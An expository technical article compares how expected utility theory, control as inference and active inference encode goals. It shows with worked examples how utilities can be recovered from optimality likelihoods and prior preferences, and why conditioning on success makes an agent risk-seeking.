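# Recovering utility functions from log prior preferences and optimality likelihoods

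## What do expected utility, optimality likelihoods and prior preferences mean?

Expected utility theory, control as inference and active inference are three formal accounts of how an agent chooses when it is unsure what its actions will cause. Expected utility theory represents an agent's goals as numbers, called utilities, attached to outcomes, and the agent takes the action with the highest average utility. Control as inference, from robotics and machine learning, turns utilities into probabilities that a step of behaviour is "optimal". The agent then infers which actions are likely, assuming every step was optimal. Active inference, from theoretical neuroscience, represents goals as a probability distribution in which preferred outcomes are likely. The agent acts to bring its predictions into line with that distribution. The last two frameworks express goals as probabilities, so working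 out what their agents value means recovering utilities from those probabilities.

### Lotteries and utility

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to 1. A utility function u gives every outcome x a number u(x), and the expected utility of a lottery L is the average of those numbers, weighted by the lottery's probabilities:

EU(L) = Σ L(x) · u(x)

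For example, a decision problem might have three outcomes: good, middling and bad, with utilities 2, 1 and 0. A safe action always gives the middling outcome, so its expected utility is 1. A gamble gives the good outcome with probability 0.45 and the bad outcome with probability 0.55, so its expected utility is 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.9. An expected-utility maximizer takes the safe action because its expected utility is higher by 0.1.

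It is fair to ask what the 2, the 1 and the 0 measure. The standard answer comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which starts from an agent's preferences between lotteries and derives the numbers from them. In modern textbook form the preferences have to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
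- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a mixture of L with any third lottery N is at least as good as the same mixture of M with N.

Expected utility depends mainly on the independence condition. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin before the agent's choice takes effect. On heads the choice goes ahead, and on tails the bad outcome occurs whatever the agent chose. Under independence, an agent that prefers the safe action to the gamble must still prefer it when the coin toss is added, because the tails outcome is the same either way. Many people violate this condition in experiments, so it is better understood as a standard of consistency than as a description of human choice.

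If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function u such that the agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Conversely, preferences that rank lotteries by expected utility always meet the conditions. The function u is unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning that any other function v that represents the same preferences in this way has the form v = a·u + b with a > 0.

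By continuity, every outcome x has some probability m at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for sure and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability m and the worst with probability 1 − m. Any utility function that represents the preferences must therefore put x a fraction m of the way from worst to best. This makes the function unique except for the utility it gives the worst outcome and how far above that it puts the best. Giving the middling outcome above a utility of 1 on a scale from 0 to 2 means only that its m is 0.5.

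Replacing u by 3u + 5, for instance, changes the utilities to 11, 8 and 5. The safe action then has expected utility 8 and the gamble 7.7, so the safe action is still better. Squaring the original utilities gives 4, 1 and 0, which keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but the gamble now has expected utility 1.8 and the safe action 1. A transformation can therefore preserve the ranking of sure outcomes and still reverse a choice between lotteries. This matters here because both probabilistic frameworks exponentiate utilities, and the exponential is not an affine function.

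### Acting over several steps

Most agents of interest make a sequence of choices. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) models this with the standard framework, a Markov decision process. At each time t, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). We will use a delivery robot as the example.

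The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s, such as −1 for each minute the robot spends on the road. A trajectory τ is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as depot, turn left, junction, turn right, customer's door. Its total reward R(τ) is the sum of its per-step rewards and serves as the trajectory's utility, as u does for a single choice. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, the robot might turn right at the junction with probability 0.8. When the agent cannot see the state directly, it holds a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. After seeing a smudged road sign, for example, the robot might assign probability 0.7 to being at the first junction and 0.3 to being at the second.

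Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that a policy in active inference is a fixed sequence of actions, which doesn't change in response to the states encountered along the way. "Plan" is a safer word for this.

The fields also differ in what they do with a reward function. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts the "inference culture" of economics, where researchers try to recover preferences and other hidden quantities from data, with the "control culture" of reinforcement learning, where they usually take the reward as given and look for a good policy. Recovering utilities from stored probabilities is the kind of inference economists do, applied to models that engineers and neuroscientists built.

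### Entropy, KL divergence and softmax

Three formulas recur in both frameworks. All logarithms are natural, so the unit of information is the nat.

The entropy of a distribution p, H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), measures how spread out it is. A fair coin has entropy ln 2, about 0.69, and a two-headed coin has entropy 0.

KL divergence measures how much a distribution q differs from a distribution p: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)]. For a coin that lands heads 27% of the time, the divergence from a fair coin is about 0.11. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal, and swapping q and p generally changes its value.

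Softmax turns scores u(x) into probabilities p(x) = exp(βu(x))/Z. The partition function Z is the sum of all the exponentials, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly the probabilities favour high scores. With β = 1, scores of 0 and −1 become probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27.

In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) gives the example of an agent that incurs a cost of 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent may bias the coin, but this adds a cost equal to the KL divergence between the biased coin and a fair one. The expected total cost is 0.5 if the agent leaves the coin fair and ln 2, or 0.69, if it forces tails. The total is lowest when heads has probability 0.27, at about 0.27 + 0.11 = 0.38. The softmax gives the same probability because it minimizes this total cost.

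The algebra behind this is one line. Write p for the fair coin, q for the biased one and c for the cost of an outcome. Then

E_q[c] + KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p·exp(−c)/Z) − ln Z

where Z is now the sum of p(x)·exp(−c(x)). Only the divergence on the right depends on q, and it falls to zero when q equals p·exp(−c)/Z. So whenever an agent minimizes an expected cost plus a KL divergence, and is free to choose any distribution it likes, the answer is a softmax weighted by the default distribution p. The lowest achievable total is −ln Z, here 0.38. Exponentials of reward enter control theory largely through this identity.

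### Control as inference

Levine's version of the model starts from the chain of states and actions and attaches one extra binary variable, O, to every step. O = 1 stands for "this step was optimal", and its probability, the optimality likelihood, grows exponentially with reward:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(βr(s, a))

The right-hand side can only be a probability if rewards are at most zero, which we can usually ensure by subtracting a constant from them. Levine writes the temperature as α, so β = 1/α.

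The agent then treats O = 1 at every step as if it were an observation and applies Bayes' rule. Because the step likelihoods multiply, the rewards in the exponent add up:

p(τ | O = 1 at every step) ∝ p(s₁) · Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · exp(βR(τ))

The factors before the exponential give the probability that the environment produces those states in response to those actions. Levine assumes that all actions are equally likely before any conditioning. This loses no generality because the reward can include a preference for some actions. Suppose the robot has only two routes, with the same number of steps and total rewards of −3 and −4, on roads that always lead where the map shows. With β = 1, the routes get weights of about 0.050 and 0.018, which normalize to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

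Conditioning can be pictured as filtering random runs. The robot drives at random many times. At each step, a coin comes up "optimal" with probability exp(βr), and a run is discarded if any of its tosses fails. The remaining runs follow the distribution above. Among those that passed through a given junction, the share that turned right is the policy's probability of turning right there.

Levine computes the policy without simulating all those failures, using a backward pass from the last step to the first. This pass computes, for each state and action, the probability that all the remaining steps are optimal. Dividing this by the corresponding probability for the state alone gives the policy, up to a constant factor. The logarithms of these probabilities act as softened versions of the value functions in ordinary reinforcement learning, which give the total reward an agent can expect from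 a given point on.

Levine traces the model to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1960 described how an algorithm for estimating hidden states can also solve control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In 2003 Hagai Attias planned by conditioning a model on a start state and a goal state. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that the action sequence found in this way does not maximize expected reward, and they built a model that does. Their binary variable equals 1 with a probability that is linear in reward, after rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They average over episodes of every length, with weights that shrink by a discount factor γ per step. The probability of seeing a 1 is then exactly (1 − γ) times the expected discounted reward, so maximizing one maximizes the other.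 For a single choice with utilities 2, 1 and 0, rescaled to 1, 0.5 and 0, a linear rule gives success probabilities of 0.5 for the safe action and 0.45 for the gamble, which are half their expected utilities. Toussaint (2009) later wrote that, whereas sensor processing infers states from observations, these methods compute "a posterior over actions conditioned on goals".

The exponential came from a separate line of work on optimal control. In 2005 Kappen, in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, studied noisy systems in continuous time. He found that taking an exponential of the cost-to-go, the expected cost still ahead under the best control, turned a hard nonlinear equation into a linear one. This requires control to be penalized lightly in directions where noise is strong and heavily where it is weak. A year later Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision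 problems*, obtained a linear equation for discrete states. His agent sets transition probabilities directly and is penalized by a KL divergence for departing from the system's uncontrolled behaviour. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the whole control problem as the minimization of a single KL divergence over trajectories, with Kappen's continuous theory as a special case.

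Brian Ziebart worked in the opposite direction, from behaviour to goals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled the routes of real drivers with a distribution over decisions and used it to infer preferences and destinations. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended the approach to settings where information arrives step by step as the agent acts. Levine's tutorial showed how these lines of work fit into one framework.

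### Active inference

Active inference has no optimality variable O. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) identifies the main difference between the two frameworks as where they encode goals. Control as inference leaves the agent's model of the world unchanged and adds a variable to represent the goals, whereas active inference builds them into the model itself, as a biased distribution over what the agent will observe.

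The model contains hidden states s, observed outcomes o and a plan π. For each plan the agent predicts which states and outcomes will follow, and q(s | π) and q(o | π) denote those predictions. Beside them stands the preference distribution p̃(o), also known as prior preferences, in which likelier means more preferred. To encode a reward function, Da Costa and colleagues use a softmax:

p̃(o) = exp(βr(o))/Z

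They write this distribution as C and define it over states. Millidge and colleagues give a version with ln p̃ on the left-hand side. This appears to be a mistake, because their argument works only if p̃ itself is proportional to the exponential.

An agent compares plans by their expected free energy G, and lower is better:

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))]

Both averages run over the outcomes that the agent predicts under the plan. The average of ln p̃(o) is the expected log preference, which Millidge and colleagues call extrinsic value. It is high when the plan leads to outcomes that are likely under p̃. The average KL divergence is the expected information gain, or epistemic term, which they call intrinsic value. It measures how much the agent expects its beliefs about the hidden state to change after it sees an outcome. For the robot that gives the two junctions probabilities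 of 0.7 and 0.3, driving up to a legible sign would identify the junction and has an expected information gain of 0.61, the entropy of the robot's belief. Driving up to another smudged sign that reveals nothing has a gain of 0. Both terms have a minus sign in G, so an agent that minimizes G seeks outcomes that are both preferred and informative.

The literature often splits G differently. The expected information gain equals the entropy of the predicted outcomes minus the average entropy of outcomes once the state is known. Substituting this into the formula gives

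G(π) = KL(q(o | π) ‖ p̃(o)) + E[H(p(o | s))]

where the average on the right runs over the predicted states. The divergence goes by the name of risk and the remaining term by the name of ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues use this form with preferences over states in place of outcomes. When the agent sees the state directly there is no ambiguity, and their G reduces to the divergence alone.

The standard scheme turns G into behaviour with another softmax, which gives each plan π a probability proportional to exp(−G(π)). The agent then adds up the probabilities of all plans that begin with the same action and takes the action with the largest sum.

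The framework grew out of the free energy principle, which Karl Friston, James Kilner and Lee Harrison applied to the brain in 2006. The principle says that an organism keeps its variational free energy low. This quantity is an upper bound on how improbable the organism's observations are under its own model of the world. The organism can lower it through perception, by revising its beliefs, or through action, by changing what it observes. Because variational free energy concerns past and present observations, while planning involves future ones, Friston and colleagues added expected free energy to score plans. By 2017 they had a version that treats choosing a plan as another inference. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues cite applications in neuroscience, psychiatry, machine learning and robotics.

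### One set of goals, stored three ways

The three outcomes from the beginning fit all of these models. In expected utility theory, the agent's goals are the utilities 2, 1 and 0. For control as inference, we subtract 2 from each utility, which doesn't change how the agent ranks lotteries, and set β = 1. For active inference, we apply the softmax to the utilities with the same β.

| Outcome | Utility u | Optimality likelihood p(O = 1) | Preference distribution p̃ |
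|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| middling | 1 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| bad | 0 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

In each column of probabilities, good is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable as middling, and middling is e times as probable as bad. Taking logarithms therefore recovers the original utilities, up to an additive constant. But an expected-utility maximizer averages the utilities, while the other agents condition on O = 1 or minimize G. The safe action and the gamble differ by only 0.1 in expected utility, so a small change in how an agent weighs outcomes could reverse its choice. This leaves open whether storing goals as probabilities changes only the notation or also the choices an agent can make.

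## How is a utility function read off from log probabilities?

If a preference distribution is a softmax of an agent's utilities, its logarithm is also a utility function for that agent. Ranking actions by expected log probability therefore gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility.

### The cross-entropy identity

Let q(x | a) be the probability that the agent gives to outcome x if it takes action a, and let p̃(x) = exp(βu(x))/Z. Taking logarithms gives ln p̃(x) = βu(x) − ln Z. Averaging both sides over the agent's predictions gives

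Σ q(x | a) · ln p̃(x) = β · EU(a) − ln Z

Averaging leaves the constant ln Z unchanged because the probabilities q(x | a) add up to 1. Z is a sum over all outcomes, so it is the same for every action. Because β is positive, the right-hand side is a positive affine transformation of expected utility. Ranking actions by either side therefore gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. The left-hand side is the cross-entropy objective, which is the negative of the cross-entropy between q and p̃.

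In the example with utilities 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, Z is e² + e + 1, or about 11.1, and ln Z is about 2.41. The preference distribution is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), and the logarithms are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The safe action always gives the middle outcome, so it scores −1.41. The gamble scores 0.45 × (−0.41) + 0.55 × (−2.41), or about −1.51. The safe action scores 0.1 higher, which is also its margin in expected utility.

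Someone who finds p̃ stored in an agent may know neither β nor the original Z. This does no harm. An unknown ln Z shifts every utility by the same amount and an unknown β stretches them all by the same factor, and expected utility theory leaves both of these open anyway. What we can recover is how far each outcome lies along the way from worst to best:

m(x) = [ln p̃(x) − ln p̃(worst)] / [ln p̃(best) − ln p̃(worst)]

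Both constants cancel. For the middling outcome this gives (−1.41 + 2.41)/(−0.41 + 2.41) = 0.5, so the agent is indifferent between getting the middling outcome for sure and a gamble with equal chances of the good outcome and the bad one. Any distribution that gives every outcome nonzero probability yields a utility function in this way.

The outcomes can also be whole trajectories, with total reward in place of u. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) derives the identity in this form. Rosas and colleagues trace it to the fact that an expectation is a sum of products of probabilities and returns, so one can rewrite the returns as log probabilities without changing the agent's preferences. The delivery robot's two routes have total rewards of −3 and −4 and probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The logarithms of these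 probabilities, −0.31 and −1.31, differ by 1, as the rewards do. Rosas and colleagues regard the identity as the foundation of active inference, which adds the epistemic term to it.

### Conditions for the identity

The normalizing constant Z, which is the sum of the exponentials of the utilities, must be finite. This holds for any finite set of outcomes with finite utilities, but it may fail for an infinite set, even if the utilities are bounded.

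The agent must also use a single p̃ for all its actions. Suppose a programmer instead normalized the preferences separately for each action, over only the outcomes that action can produce. If an action guaranteed the bad outcome, its preference distribution would put probability 1 on that outcome, and the action would score ln 1 = 0. An action that guaranteed the good outcome would also score 0, because dividing by each action's own normalizing constant removes the information about which outcome is better.

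A less obvious version of this mistake can arise when plans differ in length. If an agent adds up ln p̃ for the observation at each step, the total over T steps is β times the total reward minus T · ln Z. If every plan has the same T, the last term doesn't affect their ranking. Otherwise the sum penalizes longer plans, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. Suppose the robot gets −1 for each minute on the road and 0 for each minute at the customer's door, so that with β = 1 the preference distribution gives these observations probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. A plan with two minutes on the road has a total reward of −2 and a score of −2.63. A plan with one minute on the road and five at the door has a total reward of −1 and a score of −2.88. The robot would choose the first plan, although its reward is lower. A fixed planning horizon removes the problem.

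Finally, the average must run over the agent's predictions, with p̃ inside the logarithm.

### The order of the two distributions

Swapping the two distributions in a cross-entropy gives a different quantity and can reverse a choice between actions. Suppose the world can end up in state 0, with utility 0.001, or state 1, with utility 0. Action A leads to state 0 with probability 0.99, and action B does so with probability 0.5, so A has slightly higher expected utility. With β = 1, the preference distribution is almost even, with probability 0.50025 on state 0 and 0.49975 on state 1.

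| Score | Action A | Action B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.00099 | 0.00050 | A |
| Σ q · ln p̃ | −0.69266 | −0.69315 | A |
| Σ p̃ · ln q | −2.31 | −0.69 | B |

The swapped score in the last row measures how well an action's predictions would fit data drawn from p̃. Statisticians maximize this quantity when they fit a model q to data. Action A does badly on it because p̃ gives state 1 almost half the probability and A nearly rules that state out. The fact that state 1 is the worse state has almost no effect on the score.

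No utility function can represent the swapped ranking. An action that leads to state 0 with probability 0.01 scores −2.31, the same as A. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between this action and A reaches each state with probability 0.5, which scores −0.69. The coin toss therefore ranks above both actions, which violates the independence condition. In the example with three outcomes, the swapped score can't be used to compare the actions because both score minus infinity. This happens because p̃ gives all three outcomes some probability, but the safe action never leads to the good or bad outcome and the gamble never leads to the middling one.

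### Goals as code lengths

Data compression leads to the same equivalence. An efficient code uses short strings for common items, as Morse code uses one dot for e and four symbols for q. The best code for a distribution p̃ uses −log₂ p̃(x) bits for outcome x, so minimizing the expected number of bits is the same as maximizing expected log preference. In the example, the good, middling and bad outcomes take 0.59, 2.03 and 3.47 bits. The safe action needs 2.03 bits on average and the gamble 2.18.

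Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, uses this to define optimizing a system as reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state in a fixed code. For example, under a model in which a building site probably contains a house, a world with a finished house has a short description and a world with a pile of lumber has a long one, so turning the lumber into a house shortens the description.

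Wentworth argues for the equivalence in both directions. Given a code, the utility of each outcome is minus the length of its string. Given a utility function, there is a family of codes, one for each positive scale factor, which is our β. If we double β in the example, p̃ becomes (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) and the safe action is still the best. He also splits the expected code length into the entropy of the predicted outcomes and their KL divergence from p̃, so an agent that minimizes only the divergence has a different objective.

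One commenter under the post, localdeity, objected to the title with an example. A world takes 100 bits to describe, and an agent hates a randomly chosen quarter of the world's states and likes all the others equally. Picking out one of the liked states still takes 99.58 bits. An agent that gets everything it wants has therefore narrowed down the world by less than half a bit, which hardly looks like compression.

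The arithmetic is right, but it measures the size of the set of liked states, whereas the equivalence is about the lengths of individual strings. If liked states have utility 1 and hated ones 0, a liked state's string is β/ln 2 bits shorter. That is 1.44 bits for β = 1 and 144 bits for β = 100, and the agent makes the same choices either way. The objection is still a useful warning about the word "compression". Only the ranking of actions carries over, and the number of bits saved depends on a scale factor we can choose freely, so it doesn't measure how hard a goal is to reach or how much of the world the agent has to change.

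### Why the link is a logarithm

So far we have simply assumed that p̃ is exponential in utility. Ortega and Braun, in *A conversion between utility and information*, derive the logarithm from more basic requirements. They look for a measure of how desirable an event is, with three properties:

- The desirability of an event is a real number.
- A more probable event is more desirable, and vice versa.
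- The desirability of two events together is that of one event plus that of the other, given the first.

The paper illustrates the last property, additivity, with a breakfast. The reward for having coffee and a croissant equals the reward for the coffee plus the reward for the croissant given the coffee. Two coffees need not be worth twice as much as one, because the reward for the second is conditional on having had the first.

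Probabilities follow the same pattern with multiplication, since P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B | A). A function f that turns probabilities into desirabilities must therefore be increasing and satisfy f(p · q) = f(p) + f(q). For example, an event with probability 1/8 is as likely as three fair coins all landing heads, so f(1/8) must be three times f(1/2).

Ortega and Braun (2010) give a full proof in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, using a squeeze argument. For any probabilities p and q between 0 and 1 and any large whole number n, there is a whole number m for which pⁿ lies between qᵐ⁺¹ and qᵐ. Since f is increasing and turns powers into multiples, n · f(p) lies between (m + 1) · f(q) and m · f(q). Both f(p) and f(q) are negative, so f(p)/f(q) lies between m/n and (m + 1)/n. The natural logarithm has the same properties, so ln p/ln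 q lies in the same interval. The interval shrinks to a point as n grows, so the two ratios are equal and f(p) = k · ln p for some positive constant k, which corresponds to the temperature 1/β.

Additivity is a natural requirement for agents like the robot, whose total reward is a sum over steps while the probability of a run of steps is a product. However, the logarithm gives correct utilities only for fully specified outcomes. In the example, the event "good or middling" has probability 0.91 under p̃, so its desirability is ln 0.91, or −0.09, which is higher than the −0.41 of the good outcome alone. In expected utility theory, a lottery between the good and middling outcomes can never be better than the good outcome for sure. The logarithm of the total probability of several outcomes is therefore not a utility that an expected-utility maximizer would use.

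The requirement that likelier events be more desirable also limits the theorem, because the logarithm of a probability is a utility only if the probability represents a goal. A preference distribution meets this requirement by definition. Ortega and Braun, however, apply it to a distribution over everything an agent does and sees, including events outside its control. In one of their examples, an agent watches a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and gradually learns the bias. Its expected reward per toss rises from −0.69 towards −0.33, even though nothing it does affects the coin. The agent has become better at predicting the coin, but it is a stretch to say that it is getting more of what it wants.

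### A linear encoding

An older method in decision analysis dispenses with the logarithm. Cooper (1988), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, wanted to use existing inference software to make decisions. The software worked on belief networks, which are graphs of chance events and the dependencies between them. Influence diagrams add decisions and a node that assigns a value to the result. Cooper turned the decisions into chance events and replaced the value with an event that either happens or doesn't. We can call that event success and write it as O = 1, with probability

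p(O = 1 | x) = (u(x) − min u)/(max u − min u)

The worst outcome has a success probability of 0, the best has 1, and the others are spaced between them in proportion to their utility. Because the formula is affine in u, averaging it over an action's outcomes gives the action's expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1. Toussaint and Storkey later used the same linear rule for planning over many steps. As before, the rule gives the safe action a success probability of 0.5 and the gamble 0.45.

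In Cooper's worked example, a hidden variable is true with probability 0.62, given the evidence. The first action is worth 4 if the variable is true and −1 if it is false. The second is worth −3 if it is true and 7 if it is false. Rescaling these values from the range −3 to 7 to the range 0 to 1 gives success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 for the first action, and 0 and 1 for the second. Averaging over the hidden variable gives 0.51 for the first action and 0.38 for the second. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting 3 recovers the expected values of 2.1 and 0.8.

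Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, showed that one can also run this inference backwards, by conditioning on success and taking the action with the highest resulting probability. Because every action starts equally likely, Bayes' rule makes each action's probability given success proportional to its chance of success, which here is its expected utility. Conditioning on success gives the safe action a probability of 0.53 and the gamble 0.47.

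The linear encoding requires utilities to be bounded above and below. The exponential encoding of a single outcome, exp(βu), requires only an upper bound, because very bad outcomes get probabilities close to zero.

### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

Cooper's success event is a device for calculation and need not correspond to anything real. In *Expected Utility Without Utility* (1996), Castagnoli and Li Calzi propose a random benchmark, which could. They point out that a utility function scaled to run from 0 to 1 has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at or below a given level. We can therefore treat u(x) as the probability that a random benchmark V is no better than x. If V is independent of the lottery, the lottery's expected utility is the probability that its outcome is at least as good as V.

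In the example, V is either the middling outcome or the good outcome, each with probability 0.5. The safe action matches V with probability 0.5. The gamble matches or beats V exactly when it gives the good outcome, which it does with probability 0.45.

The utility of y minus that of x is then the probability that the benchmark is better than x but no better than y. This interpretation also offers an explanation of risk aversion. A risk-averse agent's utility function rises steeply at first and then flattens out, so its benchmark is probably low. Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe such an agent as a believer in Murphy's Law. They consider several candidates for the benchmark, such as the value of walking away from the choice or a minimum standard the agent is unsure of, and concede that none is completely convincing.

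Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended the result to Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. They proved that if an agent's choices satisfy Savage's axioms, no one can tell from those choices whether the agent is maximizing expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. They add that utilities were already probabilities, because measuring someone's utility for x on a scale from 0 to 1 means finding the indifference probability m. With a target, m is the probability that x meets the target, an event that someone could in principle observe.

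Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility-Probability Duality*, don't accept that last step. They use the same mathematics but treat the scaled utility only as a "preference probability" that comes out of the measurement procedure, and they prefer to keep beliefs about what will happen separate from preferences about it. The choices are the same either way, so the dispute is about interpretation.

However, choices do depend on whether the target is independent of the returns. Suppose an investor wants a return of at least 2% after inflation. A nominal return of 5% meets this target if inflation is 1% but misses it if inflation is 6%. Two portfolios could have the same distribution of nominal returns but different chances of success, because one tends to pay well when inflation is low and the other when it is high. Any utility function of the nominal return alone would give them the same expected utility.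 Bordley and LiCalzi suggest restating the returns and the target in real terms, which can make them independent.

*On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that a utility function over several attributes cannot always be a cumulative distribution function. For example, someone facing rain might give utility 0.9 to having only an umbrella, 0.9 to only a raincoat, 1 to both and 0 to neither. If these were cumulative probabilities, the probability that the target requires both items would be 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.8. Cooper's encoding still works because it needs only a number between 0 and 1 for each combination.

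### One set of numbers, two utility functions

We cannot tell from a stored probability alone whether it is exponential or linear in utility, and the difference can change which action is best. Suppose the success probabilities are 1.00, 0.37 and 0.14 for the good, middling and bad outcomes. If they are exponential in utility, we take logarithms, which puts the middling outcome about halfway between bad and good. An action that guarantees the middling outcome is then better than a gamble with a 45% chance of the good outcome and a 55% chance of the bad one. If they are linear, we only rescale them, which puts the middling outcome 27% of the way from bad to good and makes the gamble better.

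The same problem arises with distributions over outcomes. The benchmark in the example gives probability 0.5 to the good outcome, 0.5 to the middling one and 0 to the bad one. Read as a target, this distribution represents the utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. If we gave it to an active inference agent as its preference distribution, the agent would be indifferent between the good and middling outcomes and treat the bad one as infinitely bad.

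## Does conditioning on success lead to the same choices as maximizing expected utility?

An agent that conditions on success ranks its actions by how likely they are to succeed. When outcomes are uncertain, this ranking can differ from the ranking by expected utility. With β = 1, for example, the agent prefers the gamble to the safe action, although the gamble has lower expected utility.

### Ranking actions by their chance of success

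For a given trajectory, each step is optimal with probability exp(βr), so all the steps are optimal with probability exp(βR). An action can usually lead to several trajectories, and its chance of success is an average over them:

p(O = 1 at every step | a) = E[exp(βR) | a]

Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order of the actions, so we can treat the agent as ranking them by ln E[exp(βR)]. An expected-utility maximizer with utility R ranks them by E[R]. The logarithm is applied after averaging and the exponential before, so they don't cancel, and ln E[exp(βR)] is at least βE[R], with equality only when the total reward is certain.

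In the example, the rewards are 0, −1 and −2 for the good, middling and bad outcomes. The safe action succeeds with probability exp(−β) and the gamble with probability 0.45 + 0.55 · exp(−2β). Writing x for exp(−β), the gamble's chance minus the safe action's is

0.45 − x + 0.55x² = (1 − x)(0.45 − 0.55x)

Since x is below 1, this is positive exactly when x < 9/11, so the agent prefers the gamble when β exceeds ln(11/9), about 0.20.

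At β = 1, the gamble succeeds with probability 0.52 and the safe action with probability 0.37. If both actions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the gamble a probability of 0.52/(0.52 + 0.37), or about 0.59, conditional on success. A softmax over the expected utilities gives it 0.475.

The two rankings always agree if the outcome of every action is certain. They also agree if only two total rewards are possible, as in a win-or-lose game, because exp(βR) is then a positive affine function of R. Cooper's linear encoding makes the rankings agree in one-shot choices for the same reason.

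### β as an attitude to risk

An agent that ranks actions by E[exp(βR)] still maximizes expected utility and meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but its utility function is exp(βR) rather than R. The exponential is increasing, so the agent ranks sure outcomes in the same order as R. The exponential also curves upwards, which makes the agent risk-seeking.

With β = 1, the middling outcome is then only 27% of the way from bad to good, so a 45% chance of the good outcome makes the gamble better. Taking logarithms of the agent's success probabilities recovers the designer's reward function, but predicting the agent's choices between lotteries requires using the probabilities themselves as utilities.

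The size of β, which made no difference to the cross-entropy objective, now matters. One way to see its effect is through the certainty equivalent, the sure reward that the agent finds exactly as good as an uncertain one:

CE = (1/β) · ln E[exp(βR)]

On the original scale from 0 to 2, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.9 and a certainty equivalent of 1.35 at β = 1. For small β, Rosas and colleagues approximate the certainty equivalent as E[R] + (β/2) · Var[R]. The gamble's variance is 0.99, so its certainty equivalent is about 0.9 + 0.495β, which exceeds the safe action's value of 1 when β is above about 0.202. The exact threshold is 0.201.

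Ronald Howard and James Matheson founded risk-sensitive control in 1972 with their work on agents of this type. In their work, β can be positive or negative, and a negative β makes the agent risk-averse. Control as inference allows only a positive β, because a negative one would make worse steps more likely to count as optimal. An agent that conditions on success in this way can therefore be risk-seeking about its total reward but never risk-averse.

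The exponential does have the practical advantage of letting the agent plan backwards from the last step, considering only the rewards still to come. This works because adding 5 to every possible reward raises the certainty equivalent by exactly 5. Rosas and colleagues point out that, among curved utility functions, only exponentials have this property when rewards are additive. An agent whose utility was, for instance, the square root of its total reward would also have to keep track of how much it had already collected.

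### The Gibbs variational identity

There is another way to understand the preference for risk. Let p be a probability distribution and f a function for which Z = E_p[exp(f)] is finite. The Gibbs variational identity is

ln E_p[exp(f)] = max over q of { E_q[f] − KL(q ‖ p) }

The proof uses the same algebra as Todorov's biased coin, with f in place of minus the cost. If q*(x) = p(x) · exp(f(x))/Z, then

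E_q[f] − KL(q ‖ p) = ln Z − KL(q ‖ q*)

The right-hand side is largest when q = q*, where it equals ln Z.

Let p be the true probabilities of the gamble and f be βR. The identity shows that the agent scores the gamble as if it could choose the probabilities itself, with a penalty equal to their KL divergence from the true ones. With β = 1, the best choice is 0.86 for the good outcome and 0.14 for the bad one. On the original scale, this gives an expected utility of 1.72 and a penalty of 0.36, which leaves the certainty equivalent of 1.35.

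Bayes' rule gives the same odds. If the agent takes the gamble and we learn that it succeeded, the probability that the outcome was good is 0.45/0.52, or 0.86. The safe action has only one outcome, so conditioning on success can't improve its odds.

### Planning as if luck were on the agent's side

Over several steps, conditioning on success changes the probabilities of the environment as well as those of the actions:

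p(s′ | s, a, success) ∝ p(s′ | s, a) · p(all later steps optimal | s′)

Conditioning on success makes states from which success is likely more probable than they really are. As Levine explains, the agent in effect assumes that it has some control over the environment, with a penalty for moving the environment away from its true behaviour.

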